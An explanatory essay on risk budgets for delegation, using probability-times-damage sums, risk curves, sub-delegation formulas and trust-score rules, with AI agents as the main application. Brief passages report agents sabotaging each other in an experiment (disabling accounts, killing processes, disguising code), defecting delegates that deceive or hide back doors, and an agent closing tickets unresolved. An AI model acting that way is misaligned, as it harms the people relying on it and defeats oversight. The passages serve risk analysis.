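# Risk Budgets for Delegation: Expected Harm as Probability Times Damage

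## What it means to put a number on the risk of delegating

Delegation means handing a task, usually with some authority, to someone else. The *principal* is the person or organisation that hands over the task and bears the consequences. The *delegate* receives it and may be an employee, a contractor, a firm or a computer program. Delegates make mistakes and occasionally steal, so every principal accepts some risk of loss in return for work it could not or did not want to do itself. A *risk budget* is the principal's limit on that risk. To stay within it, the principal needs a way to quantify the harm each delegate might cause.

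*Core Concepts*, a page of Ozzie Gooen's online Delegation Risk Framework, uses the example of a company owner who lets an employee sign cheques. It works through three *harm modes*, which are specific ways the delegate could cause harm.

| Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Unauthorised payment | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
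| Fraud | 0.0001 | $500,000 | $50 |

The last column adds up to $110, which is the *expected harm* of letting this employee sign. For harm modes numbered 1 to n, with probabilities p and damages d, the formula is:

expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Gooen calls this sum "delegation risk". It has to be stated for a period. If the probabilities in the table are yearly, the expected harm from delegating cheque-signing is $110 a year; if they are monthly, it is $1,320 a year. The $110 is the average yearly loss over a very long run. In almost 99 years out of 100 the owner loses nothing, and in the remaining one the loss is at least $1,000. The owner can compare the average with the value of not having to sign every cheque, or with a budget. If the company's budget for all delegation is $200 a year, the cheque-signer uses a little over half, and a second delegate with an expected harm of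 $120 a year would not fit.

### The older definition from risk analysis

Engineers used this sum long before anyone applied it to delegates. *Definition of Risk*, a page in TU Delft's engineering textbook, takes it as the primary definition and gives the unit as euros per year. The page also quotes a more general definition from two American risk consultants, published in the first volume of the journal *Risk Analysis*.

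In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers for each scenario form a *triplet* of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole set of triplets. The first three columns of the cheque table are such a set. They add that the scenarios should not overlap. A fraud is usually an unauthorised payment too, so the owner has to decide which row covers it, or the same cheque will be counted twice.

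They object to the fourth column. They call the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the bottom two rows of the cheque table, unauthorised payment and fraud contribute $50 each, yet one would hurt the company and the other might close it. *Delegation Risk*, Gooen's own overview page, gives the larger example of a nuclear plant with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The product is $10,000 a year, the same as for a warehouse clerk who ruins $10,000 of stock every year.

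Kaplan and Garrick propose replacing the single number with a *risk curve*. They sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging, to get the chance of losing at least a given amount. For the cheque-signer, the chance of losing $1,000 or more is 1.11%, the chance of losing $50,000 or more is 0.11%, and the chance of losing $500,000 is 0.01%. They think one curve is not enough, because nobody knows the true frequencies. Their fuller definition replaces each probability with a spread of possible frequencies, which turns the curve into a family of curves, each held with a stated degree of confidence. They also add a last line to the list for everything the analyst has not thought of. Its probability has to be estimated from the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing of the kind has happened yet.

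This is a serious objection to treating the product as the whole of the risk, but a weaker one to computing it. A budget needs a number that can be compared with a limit, and curves can't always be ranked. Kaplan and Garrick point out that when the curves of two designs cross, neither risk is plainly the larger. They accept that a curve can be reduced to a number by averaging the damage, or some weighted version of it, but warn of "a great loss of information". The practical answer is to compute the sum and keep the list it came from, which is roughly what TU Delft recommends when it pairs the expected value with a risk curve.

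Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A delegate often knows things about the task, and about itself, that the principal does not, so the two can honestly arrive at different totals for the same arrangement. Kaplan and Garrick also hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. On that view, a delegate whose risk is well under the budget may still be a bad choice if another could do the same work with less risk at little extra cost.

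### Where the delegation version comes from

Gooen's framework applies the engineers' sum to all kinds of delegates, with AI systems as its main application. It distinguishes *delegation exposure*, the collection of possible harms from delegating a task, from *delegation risk*, the sum of those harms weighted by their probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick made nearly the same distinction when they defined a hazard as the list of scenarios and damages without their probabilities. The distinction is useful because a principal can often tell what a delegate is able to do long before it can estimate how likely the delegate is to do it.

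The framework's *Introduction* lists two advantages of the number. The first is that a principal can use it to compare delegates and track changes over time. The second is that it is neutral between remedies, since it falls whether the principal picks a more trustworthy delegate, adds a check on the work, or narrows what the delegate can do. The same page includes the caveat that the result is "only as good as your estimates".

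In *About This Site*, Gooen says he wrote the framework's roughly 100,000 words over a few days with substantial help from AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude. He describes the formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated", warns that some specific claims and citations may be invented, and notes that all but one of the case studies are hypothetical. Nobody has tested the approach at scale on AI systems. The cheque-signer's one-in-ten-thousand chance of fraud is therefore a made-up figure that only illustrates the arithmetic. The arithmetic itself comes from fields that have used it for decades, with mixed results. Gooen's introduction calls the record of nuclear safety impressive and that of financial risk management more mixed.

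### Delegates that hire delegates

Principals have always had to deal with *sub-delegation*, in which a delegate passes part of its task, and perhaps its authority, to someone else, as when a builder hires an electrician. AI agents have made this faster and cheaper. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money, and such agents now routinely start and instruct other agents.

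In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* listed several products that ran multiple copies of a model on one problem, and predicted that such systems would become near-ubiquitous. By November 2026, delegation between agents was an ordinary product feature. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to the company's programming tool Claude Code, Claude reads a short description of each available subagent and decides for itself when to hand over a task. The subagent then works separately, with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns its results. The guide also covers nested subagents, which are started by other subagents. Anthropic also describes an optional team mode in which one session assigns work to the others and combines what they produce. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents split a task, work in parallel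 and coordinate on a message board, while a verifier checks the result.

A person who types one request into such a tool may therefore be the principal of a dozen delegates without having chosen any of them. Interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic also found that agents cooperate efficiently when one treats another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as peers with separate goals.

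One of the experiments shows that a list of harm modes made one delegate at a time can miss harms that come from the combination of delegates. The researchers gave three copies of the same model the same piece of server software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Every model they tested took the resulting interference for deliberate obstruction. Agents disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Someone listing the harm modes of a single agent with a routine rewriting job would probably not have included locking other agents out of the server.

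The most developed statement of what delegation between agents should look like comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as more than splitting up a task, because authority, responsibility and accountability move along with the work. They set five requirements:

- The delegator keeps assessing what a delegate can do and how loaded it is, including which sub-delegates it is using.
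- It can replace a delegate in the middle of a task.
- Records make it possible to tell incompetence from malice.
- Markets with bids and reputations match tasks to delegates at large scale.
- The system as a whole withstands failures that spread, including those that arise when too many agents rest on the same underlying model.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose more specific rules that bear directly on harm. A delegator should hand over only work whose result someone can check, splitting the task further until that is possible. A sub-delegate should receive a strict subset of its delegator's permissions. If A hires B and B hires C, B is liable to A for C's failures. For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They also suggest signed spending mandates,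 which cap the money a failed task can lose.

The proposal does not put a number on the risk of delegating, though it includes what such a number would need. Its list of task characteristics includes *criticality*, which covers how bad a failure would be, and *uncertainty*, which covers how likely success is. It also calls for delegators to obtain concrete estimates of success rate, cost and duration before choosing among plans. But it never multiplies a probability by a damage, adds up the results over delegates, or sets a maximum acceptable total. A success rate would not be an adequate substitute, because one of the threats the proposal lists is a delegate that completes its task properly and hides a back door in the result. Such a delegate has a perfect success rate and could still be the most dangerous one in the system. The proposal gives a good deal of guidance on making delegation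 safer, but leaves open how a principal would know that it was safe enough.

### What a budget can limit

"Risk budget" can mean a ceiling on any of several quantities, and these quantities rank delegates in different orders. Suppose a company has a clerk with a 10% chance each year of making a $1,000 mistake and a treasurer with a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100,000, and neither can cause any other harm.

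| Measure, per year | Clerk | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 | $100 |
| Probability of any harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 5% | $1,000 | $2,000 |

*Expected harm* is the same for both. The *probability of any harm*, the chance that at least one harmful event of a stated kind occurs anywhere in the system, is a hundred times higher for the clerk, since it doesn't account for the size of the loss. The other two are *tail measures*, which look only at bad outcomes. *Value-at-risk* is the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability, here 5%. For the treasurer it is zero, because a loss occurs in only one year in a thousand, which is less than 5%. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, here also 5%. Out of a thousand years, the treasurer's worst fifty include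 one disaster and forty-nine years without loss, an average of $2,000, while the clerk's worst fifty cost $1,000 each. Conditional value-at-risk is therefore the only one of the four measures that is higher for the treasurer.

So the choice of measure determines who gets the job. Both the clerk and the treasurer meet a ceiling of $100 on expected harm, but a ceiling of 1% on the probability of any harm rules out the clerk, and a ceiling of $1,500 on conditional value-at-risk rules out the treasurer. Adding up risk across many delegates is harder, partly because tail measures do not simply sum.

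Recent proposals for AI agents use the word "budget" in incompatible ways. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) limits the probability of any harm by bounding the chance that even one catastrophic activation occurs. *Activation* is the moment a delegate receives the power to take an action that could cause that harm. Agents may create as many sub-agents as they like inside a sealed test environment, and the system draws on the shared budget only at activation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) limits the expected number of rule violations across all of an organisation's agents. This is close to limiting expected harm, but it counts a trivial violation the same as a ruinous one and does not settle how sub-agents' violations should count towards the total.

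*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses no probabilities. Its delegation budget has six ceilings, including the depth of the delegation chain, the number of irreversible effects, the computing cost and the cumulative "blast radius", or how much the agents' actions could affect. Each ceiling can only shrink as authority passes down the chain. These ceilings work much like a *damage cap*, which limits how much a delegate can destroy or cost, whatever the probability of failure. If the company capped the treasurer's possible losses at $5,000 a year, her expected harm would drop from $100 to $5. If the 0.1% estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, she could still lose no more than $5,000 a year.

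## Adding up expected harm over delegates

A principal with several delegates can draw up a table like the cheque-signer's for each one and add the totals. In *Delegation Risk*, Gooen does this for a hypothetical AI research assistant made up of three programs. A coordinator assigns the work, a summariser reads papers, and a code deployer puts new software into live use.

| Delegate | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Expected harm |
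|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |
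| Total | | | | $1,770 |

The summariser contributes $150, the code deployer $1,100 and the coordinator $520. The rows don't give a time period, but Gooen compares the total with a budget of $2,000 a month, and the Delegation Risk Framework's *Principles to Practice* gives the summariser's $150 as a monthly figure. The inputs are illustrative, like the cheque-signer's, but the table still shows where most of the expected harm comes from. Buggy code accounts for 56% of it and the million-dollar breach for less than 6%.

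### Why addition works for delegates that affect each other

Adding the rows may look wrong, because one delegate's failure can make another's more likely. A misrouted task, for instance, could lead to a buggy deployment. The sum still holds because of *linearity of expectation*, the theorem that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Meyer (2013), in *Linearity of Expectation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, proves it by rearranging terms. Let A and B be the losses that two delegates cause in a month, and let ω stand for one complete way the month could turn out. Then:

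E[A + B] = Σ (A(ω) + B(ω)) · Pr(ω) = Σ A(ω) · Pr(ω) + Σ B(ω) · Pr(ω) = E[A] + E[B]

A harm mode with probability p and fixed damage d causes a loss of d when it happens and none otherwise, so its average loss is p × d. The average losses of any number of harm modes can be added, even if the delegates' failures are not independent, because the averages cover every possible month, including those in which both fail.

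Meyer's most extreme example is a group of diners around a turntable with one dish for each of them. After a random spin, either everyone has their original dish back or nobody does. With n diners, each has a 1/n chance of getting their own dish back, so the expected number who do is n × 1/n = 1, the same as if their chances were independent.

The total expected harm from several delegates is the sum of their individual expected harms, whether or not their failures are related. Suppose two delegates each have a 1% monthly chance of losing $10,000. If their failures are unrelated, the expected harm is $100 + $100 = $200. If a single fault always brings down both, there is a 1% chance of losing $20,000, so the expected harm is still $200, although losing $20,000 in one month is a hundred times more likely than when the failures are unrelated.

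Using the theorem still requires getting each row right. LibreTexts' *Linearity of Expectation* explains that two fair dice have an expected total of 7 even if someone controls them to act together, "as long as each individual controlled die remains fair". Similarly, each delegate's probability of causing harm must account for what the other delegates do. Suppose the 5% chance of buggy code came from tests on correctly routed tasks, and the chance rises to 50% in the 1% of months when the coordinator misroutes one. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%, and the row should be $1,090 instead of $1,000.

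The damage column should hold the average damage when the event happens, which may differ from what the event would cost in an average month. Suppose half of all months are busy. In a busy month, the deployer has an 8% chance of shipping a bug, and the resulting outage costs $32,000. In a quiet month, the figures are 2% and $8,000. The averages are 5% and $20,000, as in the table, and their product is $1,000. But the expected harm is half of $2,560 plus half of $160, or $1,360, because bugs are more likely in the months when outages cost more. Meyer lists as a common blunder the assumption that the average of a product equals the product of the averages, which holds only under extra conditions, such as independence.

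Adding expected harms also assumes that the damage from two failures together equals the sum of their separate damages. Suppose two delegates each keep a copy of the same customer records, and each has a 1% monthly chance of losing its copy. Replacing one copy costs $100, but losing both costs $500,000. With one row per delegate, the total expected harm is $2. The principal needs a third row for the loss of both copies, and its probability does depend on how often the failures coincide. That row adds about $50 if the failures are independent and about $5,000 if they always coincide. Adding can also overstate the harm, since two faults that take the same website offline at the same hour cause only one outage.

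### Time periods, baselines and double counting

In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary*, Gooen defines delegation risk as an amount of money per time period, but his examples do not always keep to one period. The framework's *A Walk-Through* begins with Alice, who gives a courier $1,000 in cash to carry across town. Loss, theft, delay and partial delivery add up to an expected harm of $42.50 per delivery. Later, an overseer adds up the expected harms of three deliveries in progress, $16.50, $180 and $8.25. She compares the total, $204.75, with a budget of $500 a day and concludes that 41% of it is in use. That is correct only if the couriers make no other trips that day. If each made three similar trips, the day's total would be $614.25, which is over the budget.

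The overseer also multiplies each delivery's risk by its duration in hours, which raises the riskiest courier's share of the total from 88% to 97%. This would make sense if the figures were per hour, but if $180 already covers the whole trip, it counts time twice.

To decide whether to delegate, we also need to compare the expected harm with what it would have been without the delegate. If the company's own engineers would have caused the same $20,000 outage in 3% of months, handing the job to the code deployer raises the monthly probability by two percentage points, to 5%, and adds $400 of expected harm. The full $1,000 is the right figure for forecasting total losses from outages, but it overstates the expected harm from delegating.

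Finally, each event belongs in the table once. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international framework for bank supervision, contains detailed rules for recording past losses that are also useful for forecasts. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a legal case and later settles it for €1.2 million, it has lost €1.2 million, not €2.2 million. Losses with a common root cause count as a single event, so a data breach includes both the fraud losses that the bank refunds to customers and the cost of reissuing their cards.

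This grouping matters more with AI agents because they can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that acts on a bad supplier's web page and places forty orders before anyone looks. A principal can enter this as one event with forty orders' worth of damage or as forty expected orders with one order's damage each, and the expected harm is the same. Entering it both ways doubles the figure, while entering it as one event with one order's damage leaves out almost all of the harm.

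A chain of delegates can also lead to counting a loss twice. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting*, Alice hires a manager, Xavier, who hires Bob to deliver a $1,000 gem. Each of them could lose money if the delivery fails, and Gooen puts their expected losses at $33, $30 and $20. The $83 sum isn't useful to Alice, because there is only one gem and part of the other two figures is compensation that one party would owe another. If Alice is the principal, only her $33 belongs in the total. The Basel Committee treats outsourcing the same way, with a bank recording the losses it is responsible for and leaving out those the other firm pays.

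The research assistant example may also count some harm twice. Gooen puts the damage from excessive permissions at $100,000 and describes it only as "escalation". Extra permissions do no harm until someone uses them, and one obvious use is to deploy malicious code, which already has its own row. Suppose the $100,000 is an average that stands for a one-in-ten chance of the $1 million breach. The coordinator's row then implies a breach probability of 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 a month. This is inconsistent with the deployer's row, where the probability of malicious deployments from all causes is one-fifth of that.

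If the coordinator's row already includes every malicious deployment, the deployer's $100 is a duplicate and the total falls to $1,670. If the deployer's row has the right probability and excessive permissions cause no other harm, the coordinator's $500 should be removed, leaving $1,270. The $1,770 total is correct only if the rows describe separate events. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to define each row by the final loss, such as a breach, and list the routes to it underneath, each with its share of the probability.

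### What the verifier is worth

Since the code deployer uses more than half of the $2,000 budget, Gooen suggests adding a verifier, a program that checks code before it goes live. The verifier catches 99% of malicious deployments, which reduces their probability from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and their expected harm from $100 to $1. Gooen gives the new total as $671.

That figure is wrong because it includes $150 for the summariser, $1 for malicious code and $520 for the coordinator, but omits the $1,000 for buggy code. Nothing in the example suggests that the verifier catches ordinary bugs. Including the omitted amount brings the total to $1,671, so the verifier reduces expected harm by 6%, not the 62% implied by the published figure.

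The mistake could easily lead to bad decisions. A principal who believed the $671 total would think $1,329 of the budget was unused and might add a second code deployer with an expected harm of $1,100. The actual total would then be $2,771, well above the limit. The principal might also buy the wrong safeguard. A verifier that stops 99% of malicious code saves $99 a month, while testing that catches half of the ordinary bugs saves $500. Releasing new code to a tenth of users first could save more if it cut the damage from a bug by 90%.

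The $99 is probably too generous. The verifier is another delegate and needs its own rows, such as one for the cost of blocking a good deployment. The 99% also has to be the catch rate for malicious code that this deployer would write, which may be harder to detect than test samples, especially if the deployer and the verifier share blind spots.

### Accidents and defection

In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, Gooen splits the same $1,770 by kind of failure. *Accident risk* covers bugs, misunderstandings and other failures to do the task properly. *Defection risk* covers harm from a delegate that in effect pursues something other than the principal's interests, whether through deliberate deception or because its training left it with the wrong objective. He divides each row's probability between the two, so the 2% chance of misrepresenting a paper becomes 1.8% for misunderstanding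 it and 0.2% for distorting it strategically. The total does not change because each incident is counted under only one kind of risk.

| Delegate | Accident | Defection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $130 | $20 | $150 |
| Code deployer | $1,030 | $70 | $1,100 |
| Coordinator | $116 | $404 | $520 |
| Total | $1,276 | $494 | $1,770 |

Defection makes up 28% of the expected harm. The coordinator, which looked like the smaller problem in the original table, accounts for more than four-fifths of that share. Better testing would do little to reduce this harm. Gooen recommends tight limits on what a coordinator can do and human oversight of its main decisions, and reserves testing and redundancy mostly for delegates whose failures are accidents. The $494 from defection would also be much harder to estimate than the $1,276 from accidents, because accidents show up in logs and tests, while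 a defecting delegate may hide what it is doing.

The split also shows changes that the total can hide. Gooen expects more capable AI systems to have fewer accidents, but thinks they may become better at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose an upgrade halves every accident figure and doubles every defection figure. The total falls from $1,770 to $1,626, but defection rises from 28% of the total to 61%. A principal who tracked only the total might relax the controls on the coordinator.

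Banks have long made a similar distinction. The Basel categories separate internal fraud, which requires intent and at least one insider, from errors in processing transactions. A trader deliberately misstating the value of a position counts as fraud, and a clerk typing in the wrong figure as a processing error.

The boundary between error and defection is less clear for AI systems. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own but can still diverge from what the principal wants, because nobody can specify an objective completely. Their example is an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly that closes them unresolved. This could count as defection under Gooen's definition, although the agent deceived nobody and the usual remedy would be to rewrite the instructions. Gooen's figures are similarly ambiguous. The $100 row for malicious code in his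 original table becomes a "catastrophic breach" in the split, and he assigns half of it to error. If the code is malicious, the whole $100 belongs under defection, which raises defection's share of the total to 31%.

### Whether to delegate, and how much to review

Whether $1,770 a month is acceptable depends partly on what the principal gets for it. In the simplest version of the gem example, Alice hires Bob directly. She expects $1,000 from the buyer, pays Bob $50 and faces an expected loss of $30, which leaves a "net delegation value" of $920. She still has to compare that with her other options. If delivering the gem herself would carry a 1% chance of losing it and take $100 worth of her time, she would end up with $890 on average, so hiring Bob is worth $30 to her.

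*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a general form of this comparison for moving work from a person to an AI system. The move reduces total cost if, and only if:

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Here C is the cost of having the person do the work, R is the risk, and the marked symbols denote the same quantities for the AI system. The weight λ sets how much a unit of risk counts relative to a unit of cost. Suppose the research assistant costs $2,000 a month to run, and a human analyst would cost $6,000 with an expected harm of $500. If a dollar of expected harm counts the same as a dollar of cost, the assistant is the better choice, with a total of $3,770 against the analyst's $6,500. The analyst becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 3.15. A company that a single large loss could ruin might use a weight that high.

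The least dangerous delegate is not always the best one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a principal and an agent face the same problems but have different values, handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. But if the agent can reach problems that the principal cannot, delegation becomes an expected-value calculation, and a capable but misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach.

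A principal can also delegate the work and pay someone to review part of it. Darapaneni and colleagues express the expected cost per action as:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

In this equation, a is the share of actions that go ahead without human review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The factor β reflects how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When β is zero, errors do not spread, so the principal should review every action if h is greater than c and none if h is less than c.

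Suppose the code deployer makes 20 deployments a month. Its $1,100 of expected harm is then $55 per deployment. If an engineer can review each deployment for $40, reviewing them all costs $800 and is worth doing. At $75 each, the reviews would cost $1,500 to prevent $1,100 of expected harm, so the principal should skip them.

The second answer changes when errors spread. When h is less than c, the cost is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), or at full autonomy if the formula gives more than 1. With reviews at $75 and β at 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, the best share of unreviewed deployments is 20/165, or about 12%. The principal should therefore review about 88% of deployments, whereas it would review none if errors did not spread. Reviewing the remaining 12% would cost only about a dollar more per deployment on average, so a principal who is unsure of the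 inputs loses little by reviewing everything.

In their published illustrations, Darapaneni and colleagues report a best unreviewed share of 78% for an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost. But their formula gives 67% for that ratio, and gives 78% when the ratio is 0.3.

The equation treats every reviewed action as harmless. If a $40 review prevents only 60% of the $55 expected harm, it saves $33, which is less than it costs. If errors don't spread, the review has to prevent at least 73% of the harm to be worth the money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a more realistic model of review, in which a worker chooses how often to delegate a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. Checking helps only if the worker detects the error and then redoes the task successfully, so the cost of review should include the repair work.

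Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a ceiling on spending, taken from a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb on information security. Under broad assumptions, the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the code deployer, that ceiling is roughly $405 a month, about half the $800 that the review equation gives when reviews cost $40. The amounts differ because Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar buys less protection, while in the review equation with β at zero, the last review prevents as much harm as the first. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the work. If the engineer can tell in advance which deployments are risky, reviewing those first will prevent most of the harm, and the later reviews may cost more than the harm they prevent.

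Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured h or β for an agent in real use. They suggest starting by logging one agent's actions for a week and marking each as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful. For the code deployer, the log would cover about five deployments. At a 5% monthly chance of a serious bug, most likely none of them would be harmful.

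## How risk grows when delegates delegate further

Gooen's research assistant has three delegates, so its owner can list their harm modes in six rows. If those delegates can engage others, the list has no fixed length, and the owner may not know how many delegates a task involves until it is over. The expected harm of such a task still has a simple formula. A delegate's total is the harm it causes itself plus whatever its sub-delegates cause, including the delegates they engage in turn:

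total = own expected harm + Σ (average number engaged × that sub-delegate's total)

The sum runs over the different kinds of sub-delegate. If all delegates are alike, each with an expected harm of h and an average of m sub-delegates, the total T satisfies T = h + mT, so:

T = h / (1 − m)

For m = 0.6, this is 2.5h. Counting by generations gives the same answer. There is one delegate at the top, an average of 0.6 below it and 0.36 below those, and 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5. A delegate whose own expected harm is $100 per task therefore adds $250 in total, once the delegates below it are included.

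The total rises steeply as m approaches 1. It is 5h when m is 0.8, 10h at 0.9 and 20h at 0.95, so a small error in m can double the estimate. If m is 1 or more, each generation is on average at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

A principal can estimate m from records, because every delegate that the principal did not engage directly is a sub-delegate. If 100 requests led to 250 delegates, 150 of them were sub-delegates, and m is 150/250 = 0.6. The estimate may not stay accurate for long. As *Bounded Agents* points out, an AI agent chooses each step as it goes, from a context that includes retrieved documents and messages from sub-agents. A new kind of document could change the number of sub-agents without anyone changing the system.

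A limit on depth keeps the total finite for any m. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for AI research agents, gives sub-agents the same search tools as the main agent but not the tool for starting sub-agents, so delegation stops after one level. With one main agent and ten sub-agents, the total is 11h. If each of the ten could start ten more, and each of those another ten, the total would be 1,111h.

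### Different kinds of delegate

Real delegates differ, so the general formula has one equation for each kind. Suppose a planner breaks up software tasks, searchers look things up, and deployers release code. Each deployment carries the $55 of expected harm calculated earlier. The other figures are invented.

| Delegate | Own expected harm | Sub-delegates, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | $5 | 0.5 searchers | $10 |
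| Deployer | $55 | 0.5 searchers | $60 |
| Planner | $20 | 3 searchers, 0.5 deployers | $80 |

The searcher's total is $5/(1 − 0.5) = $10. The deployer's is $55 + 0.5 × $10 = $60, and the planner's is $20 + 3 × $10 + 0.5 × $60 = $80. Three-quarters of the planner's expected harm comes from delegates further down.

Loops make the total larger than it looks from any single row. Suppose each searcher also starts a new planner 5% of the time, perhaps because a question needs its own project. The three equations now depend on each other, and solving them together raises the planner's total from $80 to about $119. With more kinds of delegate, this becomes a matrix calculation, and the total is finite as long as the expected number of new delegates shrinks toward zero over successive rounds of delegation.

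The formula works even if failures are not independent, for the same reason that expected harms add up in a fixed list, but the average harm must be taken over sub-delegates rather than over kinds of task. Suppose half of a manager's tasks are easy and need one sub-delegate with an expected harm of $10, while the other half are hard and need three with $50 each. The average task has two sub-delegates, and multiplying two by $30, the average of $10 and $50, gives $60 per task. The true figure is half of $10 plus half of $150, or $80, because most sub-delegates work on hard tasks. Averaging over sub-delegates gives $40 each, which produces the correct total. The manager can also calculate the harm for easy and hard tasks separately.

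### Trust scores

The formula counts harm in full, however far down the chain it originates. If a sub-delegate four levels down causes a $20,000 outage, the principal loses $20,000 unless someone in between pays compensation. Another approach gives each link in the chain a trust score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores into one for the whole chain. *Risk Inheritance Algorithms*, a page of Gooen's framework, compares four rules for combining the scores. In its example, a principal trusts a coordinator at 0.8, and the coordinator trusts an executor at 0.7.

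| Rule | Calculation | Principal's trust in the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Take the minimum | min(0.8, 0.7) | 0.70 |
| Take the harmonic mean | 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.747 |
| Multiply and discount for depth | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |

The page recommends multiplication for safety-critical systems, calling it the most conservative rule, although the discounted version gives a lower score. The harmonic mean gives the chain a higher score than its weaker link, which is hard to justify when both links have to work.

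Whether the other rules make sense depends on what a score means. The most natural reading is the probability that a delegate does its part correctly. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for that case. If failures are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the delegates' probabilities, here 80% × 70% = 56%. If they are not independent, the chance of failure is still at most the sum of the separate chances, here 20% + 30% = 50%, so the chain works at least 50% of the time. It works at most 70% of the time, because the executor succeeds only 70% of the time, and it reaches 70% only if the executor also fails on every task where the coordinator fails.

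So the minimum rule is the best case, and multiplication falls in between. The minimum rule has some experimental support. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had a strong model rely on a weaker one to read files containing a forgery, and often found error rates closer to the weaker model's. For planning, *Capability Advertisement* suggests adding the failure probabilities, which doesn't require assuming that failures are independent. It also shows how to account for checks. If a check catches half of the executor's errors, the executor's effective success rate rises from 70% to 85%, and the chain's rises from 56% to 68%.

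None of these rules includes the damage, so none of them can give expected harm. In Gooen's example in *Delegation Risk*, the human trusts the coordinator at 0.95 and the coordinator trusts the code deployer at 0.85. Gooen multiplies these to get 0.8075 and concludes that about 19% of the potential damage from the deployer's harm modes passes back to the human. The deployer's worst harm mode is a $1 million breach, and 19.25% of that is $192,500. That is 1,925 times the breach's expected harm in the table on the same page, which is $100.

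The error comes from using a trust score in place of a probability. A score of 0.85 might be a reasonable summary of how often the deployer does good work, but it has little to do with the chance that the deployer deploys malicious code, which is 0.0001 a month. Applying the 19% to the deployer's expected harm instead of its potential damage doesn't help, because the human would bear only about $212 of the $1,100. Nobody would bear the rest, since the coordinator is a program with no money. Either way, complete trust in both links would reduce the human's risk to zero, even though the deployer would still ship bugs.

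A coordinator affects the risk from a deployer only by changing how likely the deployer is to cause harm, as when misrouted tasks lead to more bugs. The human still bears all of the resulting expected harm.

### Extra paths

Trust scores are even more misleading when there are several routes from the principal to the same delegate. One of the options in *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* combines two routes with trust t₁ and t₂ as:

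1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

The page describes this as the probability that at least one path is trustworthy, and notes that it assumes independence. Two paths with a trust of 0.56 each give 0.81, and three give 0.91. The page's sample code combines this rule with multiplication, the method the page recommends for safety-critical systems. As a result, giving a deployer a second or third coordinator always raises the deployer's score.

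The extra coordinator is also another possible source of bad instructions. If either coordinator can instruct the deployer, and each has a 44% chance of passing on a bad instruction, the chance of at least one bad instruction rises from 44% to 69%. In the research assistant, a second coordinator with the same expected harm as the first would add $520 a month, raising the total from $1,770 to $2,290 and exceeding the $2,000 budget.

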